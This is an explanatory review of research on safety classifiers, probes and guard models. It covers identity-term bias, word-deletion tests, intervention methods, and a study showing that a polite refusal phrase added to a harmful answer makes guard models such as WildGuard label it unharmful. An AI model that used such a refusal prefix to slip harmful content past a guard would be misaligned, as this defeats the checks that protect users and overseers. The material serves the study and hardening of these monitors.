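Deleting one word at a time can miss words that matter. If a prompt contains both "bomb" and "explosive", either may be enough for a "harmful" verdict, so deleting only one may not change it. Some researchers therefore delete as many words as they can without changing the verdict. The remaining words are enough for the verdict, but the classifier may not have needed them in the full text.

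A classifier can score the harmful prompt in a matched pair higher than the harmless one and still block both. This happens if the threshold is 0, the prompt about killing a person scores 3 and the one about the Python process scores 1. A classifier might also get this pair right because it has learned that "Python" is a harmless word, so the test needs many pairs with different vocabulary.

Inserting neutral text controls for the effect of adding any text at all. Suppose a request for academic formatting lowers the score by 4, and a sentence of the same length about the weather lowers it by 3. Then only 1 of the 4 points is specific to the formatting request.

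### Identity terms in toxicity classifiers

Researchers ran tests of this kind on comment moderation years before chatbots needed safety classifiers. They usually tested Perspective API, a Google service that scores online comments for toxicity. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) lists some of its scores from August 2017. "I am a man" scored 0.20, "I am a gay man" 0.57 and "I am a gay black woman" 0.87. These sentences are all harmless and differ only in their identity terms, so the terms must have caused the differences in score.

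The paper traces the problem to the training data. Most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender had toxic labels, and most of those labels were correct. The model still learned to treat the terms themselves as a sign of toxicity. Correcting the wrong labels would not have fixed this, because the data contained too few harmless comments that used the same terms.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compared Perspective's first toxicity model with a later one on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, built from templates and 50 identity terms. The first model gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences containing "homosexual", "gay" or "lesbian". The later model had the same problem to a lesser degree.

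*Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) cites AUROCs between 0.96 and 1.0 for every identity term in English as a sign that the scores are unbiased. Whether high AUROCs show this depends on which sentences are compared. Suppose harmless sentences with "gay" score 0.7, toxic sentences with "gay" score 0.9, and toxic sentences without the word score 0.6. The AUROC among sentences with "gay" is 1, but the harmless ones still score higher than the toxic sentences without the word. The 2019 study included a measure that compares harmless sentences containing an identity term with toxic sentences that lack it.

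Perspective showed the same bias on text written by language models. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), 4.1% of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained "gay", compared with 0.7% of all outputs. For a model whose training data had been strictly filtered for toxicity, the share among flagged outputs was 30.2%. One explanation is that filtering removed most of the real insults, so a larger share of the remaining flags were false alarms. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% false positives, 34% unclear and 34% toxic.

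### OpenAI's token-removal checks

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version of OpenAI's moderation model, designed to score both prompts and outputs for eight categories, such as hate and self-harm. To find which words produced high scores, the researchers removed tokens from training texts until the score dropped below 0.8. This shortened the average text from 722.3 characters to 15.9.

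They compared the remaining fragments with keyword lists and other companies' classifiers, and inferred that about 97% were indeed unsafe. They took this to mean the model was using the correct features most of the time.

This seems too generous. Sixteen characters are two or three words, which can rarely express an intention. Markov and colleagues print a harmless training example, "Threatening to kill all immigrants will get you thrown in jail". A model that reacted only to the words "kill all immigrants" would pass the token-removal check but get this sentence wrong. The keyword lists that confirmed the 97% would make the same mistake. So the check shows that the model mostly relied on alarming words rather than irrelevant ones, but it can't show that it understood how the words were used.

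The other 3% were more informative. In some texts, a full stop contributed to the score. Some fragments were almost as long as the original text, which suggested that the model had memorised the example. When a text contained a sexual insult with spaces between the letters, the remaining fragment was two meaningless letters.

Manual testing revealed more shortcuts. The model gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. It also gave high scores to sentences such as "I hate black cats!" and could classify the phrase "all immigrants." as hate. Of the 21 training examples with that phrase, 17 were hateful.

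To correct this, OpenAI generated sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", where the subject was either a group of people or an object such as a "black blanket". Only sentences that insulted a group were labelled hateful. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the area under the precision-recall curve for hate (1 is perfect) from 0.417 to 0.551, while adding 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic raised it to 0.843. The synthetic examples also lowered the same measure for extremely graphic violence, from 0.165 to 0.093. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that the bias persisted and that the word "gay" could still raise the hate score.

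### False Sense of Security

OpenAI's model processed the text with its own layers. A probe instead starts from the activations of a much larger chatbot, which presumably can tell a threat from a warning about threats. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025; peer-reviewed version published July 2026) examines whether probes use that ability and reports the fullest series of input tests on prompt probes.

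The researchers used seven chatbots from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a linear classifier that took as input the last layer's activation at the prompt's last token. The harmful prompts came from seven public datasets. The harmless ones came from Alpaca and Dolly, which contain ordinary instructions, and from SimpleQA and NaturalQuestions, which contain factual questions. They used at most 500 prompts from each dataset.

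When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the probes' accuracy was above 98%. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts how often words and short word sequences occur in each class, scored between 84% and 100% on the same task, and mostly above 95%. The datasets are therefore easy to separate by wording, but the probes may not have separated them that way, since a probe that detected harmful meaning perfectly would get the same results.

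**Unfamiliar datasets.** The researchers then trained probes on Alpaca and one harmful dataset, and tested them on three datasets the probes had not seen. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts and Dolly only harmless ones. The ranges cover all seven chatbots:

| Harmful training prompts | HarmBench prompts detected | AdvBench prompts detected | Dolly prompts correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
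| BeaverTailsEval | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 79.2–87.6% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 89.0–95.2% |

Wang and colleagues describe these as drops of 15 to 99 percentage points, but some on Dolly were as small as 4.2. Most of the probes' errors were harmful prompts they missed. Sentence form could explain a lot of this. ForbiddenQuestions is a set of questions. HarmBench's prompts were all instructions when Smith and colleagues checked them, and most of Alpaca's are too. A probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would miss nearly all of HarmBench.

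These accuracies use a fixed threshold, though. If all the scores shift downwards on a new dataset, the probe can miss every harmful prompt even though it still scores them higher than harmless ones. AUROC would have shown whether the probe still ranked the prompts correctly.

In the central experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones but kept the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for a cleaned prompt is "harmless", so low accuracy means that the probe kept flagging prompts after the harmful content was removed. One of the paper's captions states that accuracy stays high on the cleaned prompts, but the figures above it show that it drops.

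For Gemma 3 4B, with AdvBench and Alpaca as training data, accuracy was 99.0% on the original prompts and 24.4% on the cleaned ones, so the probe still flagged 75.6% of prompts like the one about bread. GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts to change their phrasing but not their harmless meaning, and accuracy rose to 82.7%. Other models gave similar results:

| Chatbot | Harmful dataset | Cleaned prompts still flagged | Paraphrased prompts still flagged |
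|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

This is strong evidence that phrasing was enough to trigger these probes. Which part of the phrasing triggered them is less clear, because a paraphrase can change the vocabulary, length and sentence form together. GPT-4o was also instructed to choose replacements that sound or look like the original word, with "launder money" becoming "lauder clothes" as the example, so some cleaned prompts may look like a harmful request with a typing error. It would have been useful to test paraphrases of the original harmful prompts as well, because if the probes had missed those too, the harmful words would have been contributing very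 little.

Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on the harmless half of XSTest, a set of prompts designed to detect models that refuse too often. The probes flagged 40–80% of these harmless prompts, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process. The researchers attribute this to trigger words. That is plausible, but most XSTest prompts are short questions, and the probes may have been responding to the question form instead. Asking how to stop a Python process would have been a good control, because it keeps the question form but removes the trigger word.

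The failures didn't depend much on the choice of probe. Logistic regression and a small neural network got only about 23–30% of the cleaned prompts right. Probes on the first or middle layer also missed most of AdvBench, as did probes on base models, which haven't yet been trained as chatbots.

When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, three of the chatbots answered correctly 96.5–100% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. The chatbots did succeed on datasets where the probes failed, but word counts easily separate these same datasets, so the cleaned prompts or XSTest would have tested understanding better.

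### A reversed ranking is not a missing signal

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger effect from deleting words. Removing the words that best predicted the label lowered the AUROC of linear probes that detect malicious prompts from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several language models. The paper concludes that the probes are sophisticated keyword counters.

The size of the drop doesn't quite fit that description. If the probe only counted the deleted words, deleting them should have left its AUROC near 0.5, the same as guessing. An AUROC below 0.10 means that the probe ranks harmful prompts below harmless ones more than 90% of the time.

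For example, suppose the alarming words add 4 points to every harmful prompt's score, the rest of the prompt subtracts 1, and every harmless prompt scores 0. Harmful prompts score 3, and AUROC is 1. Without the alarming words, they score −1, below every harmless prompt, and AUROC is 0. The probe depended on those words, but it also responded to something else that differs between the two groups.

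The deletion itself could be responsible, since harmful prompts may lose more words than harmless ones and end up shorter and more broken. Removing the same number of ordinary words from both groups would show whether this matters.

The paper also tests probes on pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent, and finds further weaknesses. As a remedy, it proposes Contrastive Intent Probing, which trains the probe on such pairs. This method did substantially better than standard probes in what the paper calls a preliminary pilot study.

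### Probes against word-based baselines

The best evidence that probes can use more than wording comes from *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, October 2026). Tsatsos trained prompt probes on XSTest itself, which pairs its 250 harmless prompts with 200 harmful ones that use the same alarming words. He divided the prompts into eight groups, keeping prompts that shared alarming words together, then trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth. A probe tested on the "kill" prompts couldn't do well by remembering that "kill" plus "Python" is harmless, because it had seen no prompts from that group in training.

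Tsatsos trained text-only classifiers on the same prompts. The best one, which counted sequences of three to five characters, reached an AUROC of 0.728, and one that counted whole words reached 0.679. The probes scored 0.878 to 0.931 and beat the best text-only classifier in all eight groups for all four models.

So the probes used something that counts of words and characters don't capture. It is harder to say whether that was intent. The text-only classifiers were trained on about 400 prompts and had no information about words that weren't in them, whereas a language model has already learned from its own training that a process is software and a person can die. A baseline that averaged pretrained word vectors would include some of this information without using the context of the sentence, and would probably narrow the gap with the probes.

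Tsatsos then tested the probes on prompts from OR-Bench, which other researchers had built in a different way. This set had 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are labeled harmless, and 655 labeled toxic.

| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
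| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

The advantage over text shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for Llama the error ranges overlap. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59–81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. The rates for harmless but alarming prompts fell in between, roughly as we would expect if the probes respond partly to harm and partly to the appearance of harm. Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, since OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation rather than an independent judgement of harm.

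A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19–34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. This makes it more likely that a shift in scores between datasets explains part of the collapse that Wang and colleagues measured on unfamiliar datasets.

Tsatsos mainly asked whether a probe trained on a base model still works on successors trained from it. In the successors, the difference between the mean harmful and mean harmless activations rotated by 17° to 35°. If the two classes form equal round clouds and only this rotation matters, a probe keeps cos θ of the separation between them after a rotation of θ, or 87% at 30°. On successors trained on another model's reasoning, the probes kept 88–98%, more than expected from the angles. One explanation is that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights w, and movement in those directions doesn't change the probe's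 score, w·x.

AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 across all the successors. The false alarms also persisted, and on the reasoning models the same probes flagged 38–68% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. Tsatsos notes that he ran no causal test and had only 450 training prompts.

### Do classifiers with better training data have the same problem?

Wang and colleagues trained their probes on hardly any harmless prompts that were written like harmful ones, so the training did little to teach the probes the difference. Companies include many such prompts in their training data for this reason. The error rates from small contrast datasets therefore probably don't apply to production classifiers, though the tendency to react to wording does seem to.

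In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026), a team that includes researchers from Anthropic, worked on probes that score a prompt and answer together. They note that false alarms on technical vocabulary persisted even though the training data for Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' probe already contained a substantial amount of harmless text from the relevant sciences.

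To test whether classifiers respond to wording rather than harmful meaning, researchers combined 64 alarming biological terms with 12 innocent contexts, such as crossword clues, translations and corrections of typing errors. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the prompts, and the researchers kept only the 448 that a second Claude model rated clearly innocent. Every probe had a lower AUROC on this set than on the ordinary biology tests. A fine-tuned language model acting as a classifier dropped by a similar amount, so the problem isn't limited to linear probes. The researchers didn't test the same contexts with harmless terms, such as a crossword clue about yeast, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the alarming words and how much from the unusual contexts.

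He and colleagues attribute probes' sensitivity to alarming words to the way probes combine scores across a text. The earlier training method averages the scores in a sliding window of 16 tokens and gives most weight to the highest-scoring windows, so one alarming term can decide the outcome. Their version averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows and adds a training penalty when scores for a harmless exchange vary sharply from window to window.

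On the biology tests with Llama 3.1 8B, this raised AUROC at low false-alarm rates from 65% to 82%. On the keyword prompts, ordinary AUROC rose by only 1.5 percentage points for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen3. One reason may be that neighbouring windows overlap. A single token falls into as many as 16 windows, so one alarming word can still raise the scores of all eight top windows. The probe also still flagged players of the game *Plague Inc.* who wanted advice on spreading a virus in the game.

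Developers can also address the problem through the training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model whose training set includes a harmless counterpart for each kind of harmful prompt. The counterpart keeps the topic and, where possible, the alarming words, but gives the request one of nine legitimate purposes, such as historical, legal, journalistic or statistical. The paper claims that the model can then tell harmful prompts from harmless ones only by their intent.

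That claim is too strong, because prompts with different purposes also use different words. If questions about the history of a poison are always harmless in training, the guard can learn that mentioning history makes a prompt safe, and attackers can exploit this by mentioning history. Academic formatting had a similar effect in Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers. The training data also includes about 21,000 examples listed under XSTest, so a good result on XSTest would not be an independent check.

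Training a classifier on word counts alone would show how often the words give away the label in pairs like HaloGuard's. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), a study of why chatbots refuse requests, used this kind of classifier to select its prompts. The researchers started with 161,430 harmful jailbreak prompts. In each round, they trained the classifier to separate these from harmless jailbreak-style prompts and kept the half it separated least well. After removing near-duplicates and requests that weren't feasible, they had 13,527 prompts. A guard that still detected these would have to be using more than word frequencies, although it could be using word order or phrasing.

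## What do interventions inside a classifier prove?

Editing a prompt shows which words or phrases change a classifier's score, but not which parts of the classifier are responsible. To find those parts, researchers keep the text the same and change an activation, a feature or an attention head. They may then conclude that the part is sufficient (changing it can change the verdict), necessary (the verdict would be different without it), or ordinarily used by the classifier (harmful content in normal text affects the verdict through it). One experiment rarely supports all three conclusions.

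Definitions of sufficiency also vary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a component sufficient only if the behaviour occurs when nothing else is active. This is much harder to show than that altering the component changes the score.

Interventions add little for a linear probe. Its score is w·h + b, so removing the direction w from the activation h leaves a score of b on every text, and adding w always raises the score. Interventions are more informative when further computation follows the edit, as in a small encoder or a guard model. Researchers can also edit the chatbot that a probe monitors, but that tests what determines the chatbot's behaviour rather than the probe's verdict.

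| Intervention | What the researcher does | What it can support | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Adds a direction to the activation | Sufficiency, for an edit of that size | The edit may be larger than anything normal text produces |
| Installation | Copies a feature's value from a harmful prompt into a matched harmless one | Sufficiency at natural values | The copied value may not fit the rest of the activation |
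| Ablation | Removes a feature, direction or component | Necessity, if the verdict changes | Other parts may carry the same information |
| Masking | Switches off a set of components chosen by training | Necessity of the whole set | Switching off the set may have much wider effects |

### Steering beyond the natural range

Steering is the easiest of these experiments to run, but its results are easy to overstate. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) re-examined an SAE feature in the chatbot Gemma 2 2B that fires on names the model doesn't recognise. When they steered with this feature, the model declined to answer 79% of questions about unfamiliar names, up from 33%. This doesn't by itself show that the model normally uses the feature to determine when to decline.

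But steering had pushed the feature far beyond its usual values. When Che and Li set it to a high value within the natural range, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. It rose by 12 points when they set the same feature, at the same token, to a value that no normal question had produced.

They therefore recommend testing features only with values copied from real inputs. Suppose a guard model gives a harmful prompt a score of 6 and a matched harmless prompt a score of 1, a natural difference of 5. Copying a feature's value from the harmful prompt into the harmless one raises the harmless prompt's score to 5, so installation reproduces (5 − 1)/5 = 80% of the difference. Copying in the other direction lowers the harmful prompt's score only to 5.5, so removal eliminates (6 − 5.5)/5 = 10%.

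Che and Li ran both tests on several features and directions. None of them came from a safety classifier.

| What they edited | Reproduced by installation | Eliminated by removal |
|---|---|---|
| The unfamiliar-name feature in Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| A difference of means for unfamiliar names in Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| The same kind of direction in Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| A set of 147 grammar features in a very small model | 95% | 95% |

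The Llama direction is almost enough to produce the behaviour, but the behaviour hardly depends on it at the edited position. The pattern in Gemma is closer to the reverse. The grammar features passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity, so a good explanation can do both, although that model had only 70 million parameters.

Removing a direction can also have a small effect because the edit covers too few places, even when the direction matters. Che and Li set a direction associated with refusing instructions to zero at one layer and one token, which lowered the refusal rate by 5 points. Removing it at every layer and token lowered the rate by 45 points.

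### Edits that open an unused route

Even an edit that uses natural values can give a false result, because it can send a signal along a route the model doesn't normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a known counterexample, which is easy to reproduce with invented numbers for a guard model.

Suppose an activation has an entry p that is 1 on harmful prompts and −1 on harmless ones, but no later layer uses it. Another entry, q, is 0 on all normal text, and a later layer adds 4q to the score. The classifier's verdicts on normal text therefore depend on neither entry. A researcher tests the direction (1, 1) in the coordinates (p, q). This direction separates harmful from harmless prompts perfectly because it includes p.

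Copying the harmful prompt's value along this direction changes the harmless prompt's activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), which raises q to 1 and the score by 4. Removing the direction from the harmful prompt's activation changes it from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), and the score falls by 2. The direction passes tests of sufficiency and necessity, even though it has no effect on the verdict on normal text.

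Changing p alone would have exposed the mistake, since the score wouldn't have moved. But a researcher with thousands of unlabeled entries may not know which ones to separate. Che and Li note that the original counterexample arises inside MLP layers, and that the model's running total, which they edited, is probably less prone to the problem.

### Redundant features

Ablation has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a feature that the classifier does use. Suppose feature a fires on weapons and feature b on threats, both have a value of 1 on a harmful prompt, and both are 0 on its harmless counterpart. How the guard combines them determines what each test finds:

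| | Score = 1 + 5 × the larger of a and b | Score = 1 + 5 × the smaller of a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, unedited | 6 | 6 |
| Harmless prompt, unedited | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless prompt, with a installed | 6 | 1 |
| Harmful prompt, with a removed | 6 | 1 |
| Harmful prompt, with both removed | 1 | 1 |

In the left column, either feature is enough. Removing *a* has no effect while *b* is present, but lowers the score by 5 once *b* is gone. A researcher who ablated the features one at a time would wrongly discard both. Word-removal tests have the same weakness. In the right column, the guard needs both features, so adding *a* alone has no effect, but removing it when both are present changes the verdict.

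*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a more general version of this. The effect of copying a component's value from one input to another depends on how much that value differs between the two inputs, while the effect of deleting the component depends on its absolute level on one of them. Without further assumptions, the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a set of components shouldn't be called "the" mechanism for a behaviour just because changing them changed the output, since other components might do the same job.

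Ablating features in combination is one option, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Researchers can instead use steering. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, relies on it because a model can re-derive a deleted property from other features or tokens. The paper acknowledges that steering takes the model outside its normal range, so using it replaces the risk of missing real features with the risk of accepting false ones.

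Che and Li use a third method, which they call rescue. They make an earlier edit that changes the behaviour, then restore only the feature under test and measure how much of the behaviour returns. In the left column of the example, an earlier edit could set both features to zero, and restoring feature a would bring the whole score back. Restoring the Llama direction reversed 26% of the earlier edit's effect, compared with the 7% that removal had eliminated. This suggests that removal alone had understated the direction's role, but most of the effect still went through other parts of the model.

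### Removing a filter and removing a pattern

Researchers often want to remove a property from an activation entirely, such as everything that distinguishes harmful from harmless text. They usually train a linear probe and delete the direction it finds. The chemistry example from the discussion of filters and patterns shows why this can fail.

There, the activation was x1 = y + d and x2 = d, where y was the label (+1 or −1) and d the amount of chemistry vocabulary, with a variance of 4. The filter was (1, −1) and the pattern (1, 0). Deleting a direction w means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it:

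h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

For the filter, h·w is y and w·w is 2. Subtracting (y/2, −y/2) leaves d + y/2 in both entries. The deletion is incomplete, even though the original probe now gives every prompt a score of zero. Each entry still has a covariance of 0.5 with y and a variance of 4.25, so its correlation with y is 0.5/√4.25, or about 0.24. If d follows a normal distribution, a new probe would reach an AUROC of about 0.64.

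Deleting the pattern direction leaves (0, d), which has no correlation with y. The pattern is proportional to the difference between the mean harmful and mean harmless activations, so deleting it makes the two means equal. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation.

That paper's method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. Fel and colleagues explain that it uses the filter to measure how much of the property is present, then subtracts that amount along the pattern. In the chemistry example, it subtracts (y, 0) and leaves (d, d).

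| Edit | Activation afterwards | Correlation with y | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the filter | (d + y/2, d + y/2) | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Delete the pattern | (0, d) | 0 | 5 |
| LEACE | (d, d) | 0 | 1 |

Deleting the pattern also removes the chemistry information in x1, so any later change in behaviour could come from that loss. LEACE avoids this problem, so it is the better choice for a necessity test.

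But equal averages don't rule out nonlinear information. If an entry is +1 on half of the harmful prompts, −1 on the other half and 0 on harmless ones, its average is the same for both classes. A linear probe can't use the entry to separate the classes, but a network that takes its absolute value can separate them perfectly. Fel and colleagues found something similar when they applied LEACE at one layer of an image model during training, to remove information about whether a bird's background was land or water. A new linear probe at that layer had an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Within two layers, the model had converted the information back into a form that linear probes could read.

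### *Refit the Probe*

A simple check for incomplete removal is to train a new probe on the edited activations. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) did this for small networks trained on formal tasks, not for safety classifiers. The tasks were to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, follow a series of rearrangements, and count how deeply brackets were nested.

After Jiang removed a probe's direction, a new probe was as accurate as the original in every case he checked. On the bracket task, one network's new probe was still 100% accurate, even though removing the old direction had lowered the network's own accuracy by nearly a third. On the other two tasks, removing one direction lowered the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%, so someone could easily have concluded that the networks didn't use the information.

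Jiang explains this with an activation that contains the label twice, as (y, y). If the probe uses only the first copy, deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still recover the label from the second copy. The network's accuracy falls only if its later layers use the deleted copy.

He then used iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly training new probes and removing their directions, up to a limit of 100, until no linear probe could beat chance. On the odd-even and rearrangement tasks, removing all these directions reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. So the networks did depend on this information, even though ablating a single direction had made it look unimportant.

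The comparison with random directions is essential when an intervention removes so much of a layer. On the bracket task, Jiang removed 100 of 128 directions, and removing 100 random directions eliminated 31–64% of above-chance accuracy. Removing only 32 of the probes' directions eliminated 83% of the transformer's above-chance accuracy, while removing 32 random directions eliminated 4%. The activations may have varied less along the random directions, so some of this gap may arise because removing the probes' directions changed the activations more.

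Many of the erasures were also incomplete, because a new probe could still beat chance at the 100-direction limit. In one odd-even network, the erasure succeeded after 23 directions, and the network's accuracy didn't change. Nonlinear information may have been enough to maintain that accuracy.

Jiang correctly argues that the size of the drop from ablating a single direction doesn't show whether a model needed the information. But Jiang gives too little weight to a large drop that ablating random directions of similar size doesn't cause. Such a drop is good evidence that the network depends on that direction, even if the same information is also available elsewhere.

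### A necessity check for safety probes

Developers of safety probes often check that a direction in a chatbot's activations detects a behaviour and that steering along it changes the behaviour. In a 2026 forum post, an independent researcher proposed adding a necessity check, which removes the direction and tests whether the behaviour becomes rarer. The experiments tested what chatbots use to produce refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so they don't show how a classifier decides whether content is harmful.

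The two usual ways of finding a direction, difference of means and logistic regression, were both unreliable. For refusal in Gemma 2, removing the difference-of-means direction raised the refusal rate by 3 points, while removing the logistic-regression direction lowered it. For sycophancy in Llama 3, the difference-of-means direction worked, but the logistic-regression direction had no clear effect.

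In the chemistry example, deleting the pattern removed everything a linear classifier could use. That follows from the algebra only for texts like those used to compute the averages, and only at the layer and token where the edit takes place, so the Gemma result doesn't contradict it. If the labelled examples also differ in formality or length, the difference of means includes those properties. On prompts that combine these properties differently, deleting the difference of means may remove mostly formality and leave the direction that matters largely intact.

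Under the proposal, the developer deals with this by computing a second difference of means, after removing the direction in which activations vary most within each class. If the two versions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80, the developer uses the plain one, and otherwise the second. The developer then deletes the chosen direction at every token. If the behaviour falls by more than chance would explain, the direction passes, and if not, the check raises an alarm. For Gemma, deleting the second version lowered refusals by 17 points, whereas deleting the plain one had raised them by 3.

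In 22 test cases, the check recovered all 17 directions that the author counted as causal and raised an alarm in the other five. The author chose the 0.80 similarity threshold using the same cases, which makes this result less impressive. Any threshold between 0.55 and 0.92 would have sorted the cases identically, because no similarity fell in that range, so 0.80 may not suit other behaviours. Even when the check raises an alarm, the chatbot may still use the direction, since other components may compensate for its removal.

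Passing the check wouldn't validate a harm classifier either. Fel and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a direction that controls refusals could be the wrong one for detecting harm.

### Refusal phrases and answer guards

The most relevant intervention study for content-safety classifiers is *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026), which examines guard models that judge a chatbot's answers. It begins with the training data. WildGuardMix, the training set for the open guard model WildGuard, contains 21,286 answers to harmful prompts. All 10,651 answers labelled as refusals are also labelled "unharmful". In the data for GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals to harmful prompts are labelled "harmful".

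This probably reflects how developers build such datasets. They tend to get harmless answers from chatbots that refuse harmful requests, and harmful answers from chatbots without safety training. In WildGuardMix, 78% of the non-refusals are harmful. A guard that labelled every refusal "unharmful" and everything else "harmful" would agree with 89% of the labels on answers to harmful prompts, without checking the answers for harmful content.

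To test whether guards had learned this shortcut, Feng and colleagues added a short, polite refusal to harmful answers and left the rest of the text unchanged. The edited answers were still harmful because the refusal didn't remove any of the harmful content. They tried three refusal phrases and counted a failure if the guard had correctly flagged the original answer but called it "unharmful" after at least one of the phrases was added. For comparison, they inserted three sentences that didn't refuse anything, such as a fact about geography.

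These are the results for sentences placed at the start of 282 harmful answers:

| Guard model | Failures with refusal phrases | Failures with comparison sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.87% | 4.96% |
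| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.03% | 3.90% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.93% | 3.55% |

WildGuard initially flagged only 67% of these answers, so the refusal phrases reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. The harmful content stayed the same and the comparison sentences had almost no effect, which is strong evidence that refusal language caused the reversals. More complete refusals caused more failures. A bare statement of inability changed 4.63% of WildGuard's verdicts, a full sentence declining the request changed 21.35%, and the same sentence with an apology changed 37.72%.

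For the larger Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard models, the refusal phrases caused only about two points more failures than the comparison sentences did. But one comparison sentence mentioned safety considerations, and it caused most of Qwen3Guard's comparison failures. It may have triggered a version of the same shortcut. If so, the comparison understates the effect of the refusal phrases.

The phrases also changed verdicts when placed in the middle or at the end of answers. On a second test set, a refusal at the end changed 59% of WildGuard's verdicts and 39% of the smaller Llama Guard's. The comparison sentences appeared only at the start of answers in the first set, so it is harder to say how much of these larger effects is specific to refusals.

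The two Nemotron guards, which were barely affected, were trained on Aegis2 or a dataset derived from it. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe answers that offer other help, explain the potential harm or change the subject, as well as direct refusals. This fits the idea that the training data produced the shortcut, but the guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods. The smaller guard was generally more vulnerable in each of the three families tested at two sizes.

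In many cases, a phrase made a guard label an answer harmless even though the guard still labelled it as complying with the request, so misclassifying the whole answer as a refusal can't explain every case. Feng and colleagues could check this because five of the guards give a separate verdict on whether the answer refuses. When a phrase changed WildGuard's harm verdict, it also changed the refusal verdict 62% of the time, compared with 19% for Qwen3Guard 8B.

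### Masking the shortcut

Feng and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut by switching off some attention heads and MLP neurons in seven of the guards. They left out the two Nemotron guards because these had little to fix. Each head and neuron had a gate, either open or closed. Training adjusted only the gates, not the weights, to split each guard into two parts.

The part to keep had to reproduce the guard's correct outputs. The part to discard had to reproduce its mistakes on up to 300 answers with refusal phrases. The training loss was

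10 × (error of the kept part) + 1 × (error of the discarded part) + 10 × (size of the discarded part)

For most guards, the examples for the kept part were 75 ordinary refusals and 75 ordinary answers that complied. The two GuardReasoner models also write out their reasoning, so for them the researchers instead compared two phrases inserted into the same answer, only one of which had caused a mistake.

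Switching off the discarded part, which contained between 0.7% and 8.6% of the heads and neurons, reduced the average failure rate from 16.39% to 3.44%. WildGuard's rate fell from 37.72% to 2.85%. The training examples all had the phrase at the start, but failures also fell when it was in the middle or at the end, and on two other test sets. Average F1 for harmfulness hardly changed, and the guards still recognised 96.9% of real refusals, down from 98.9%.

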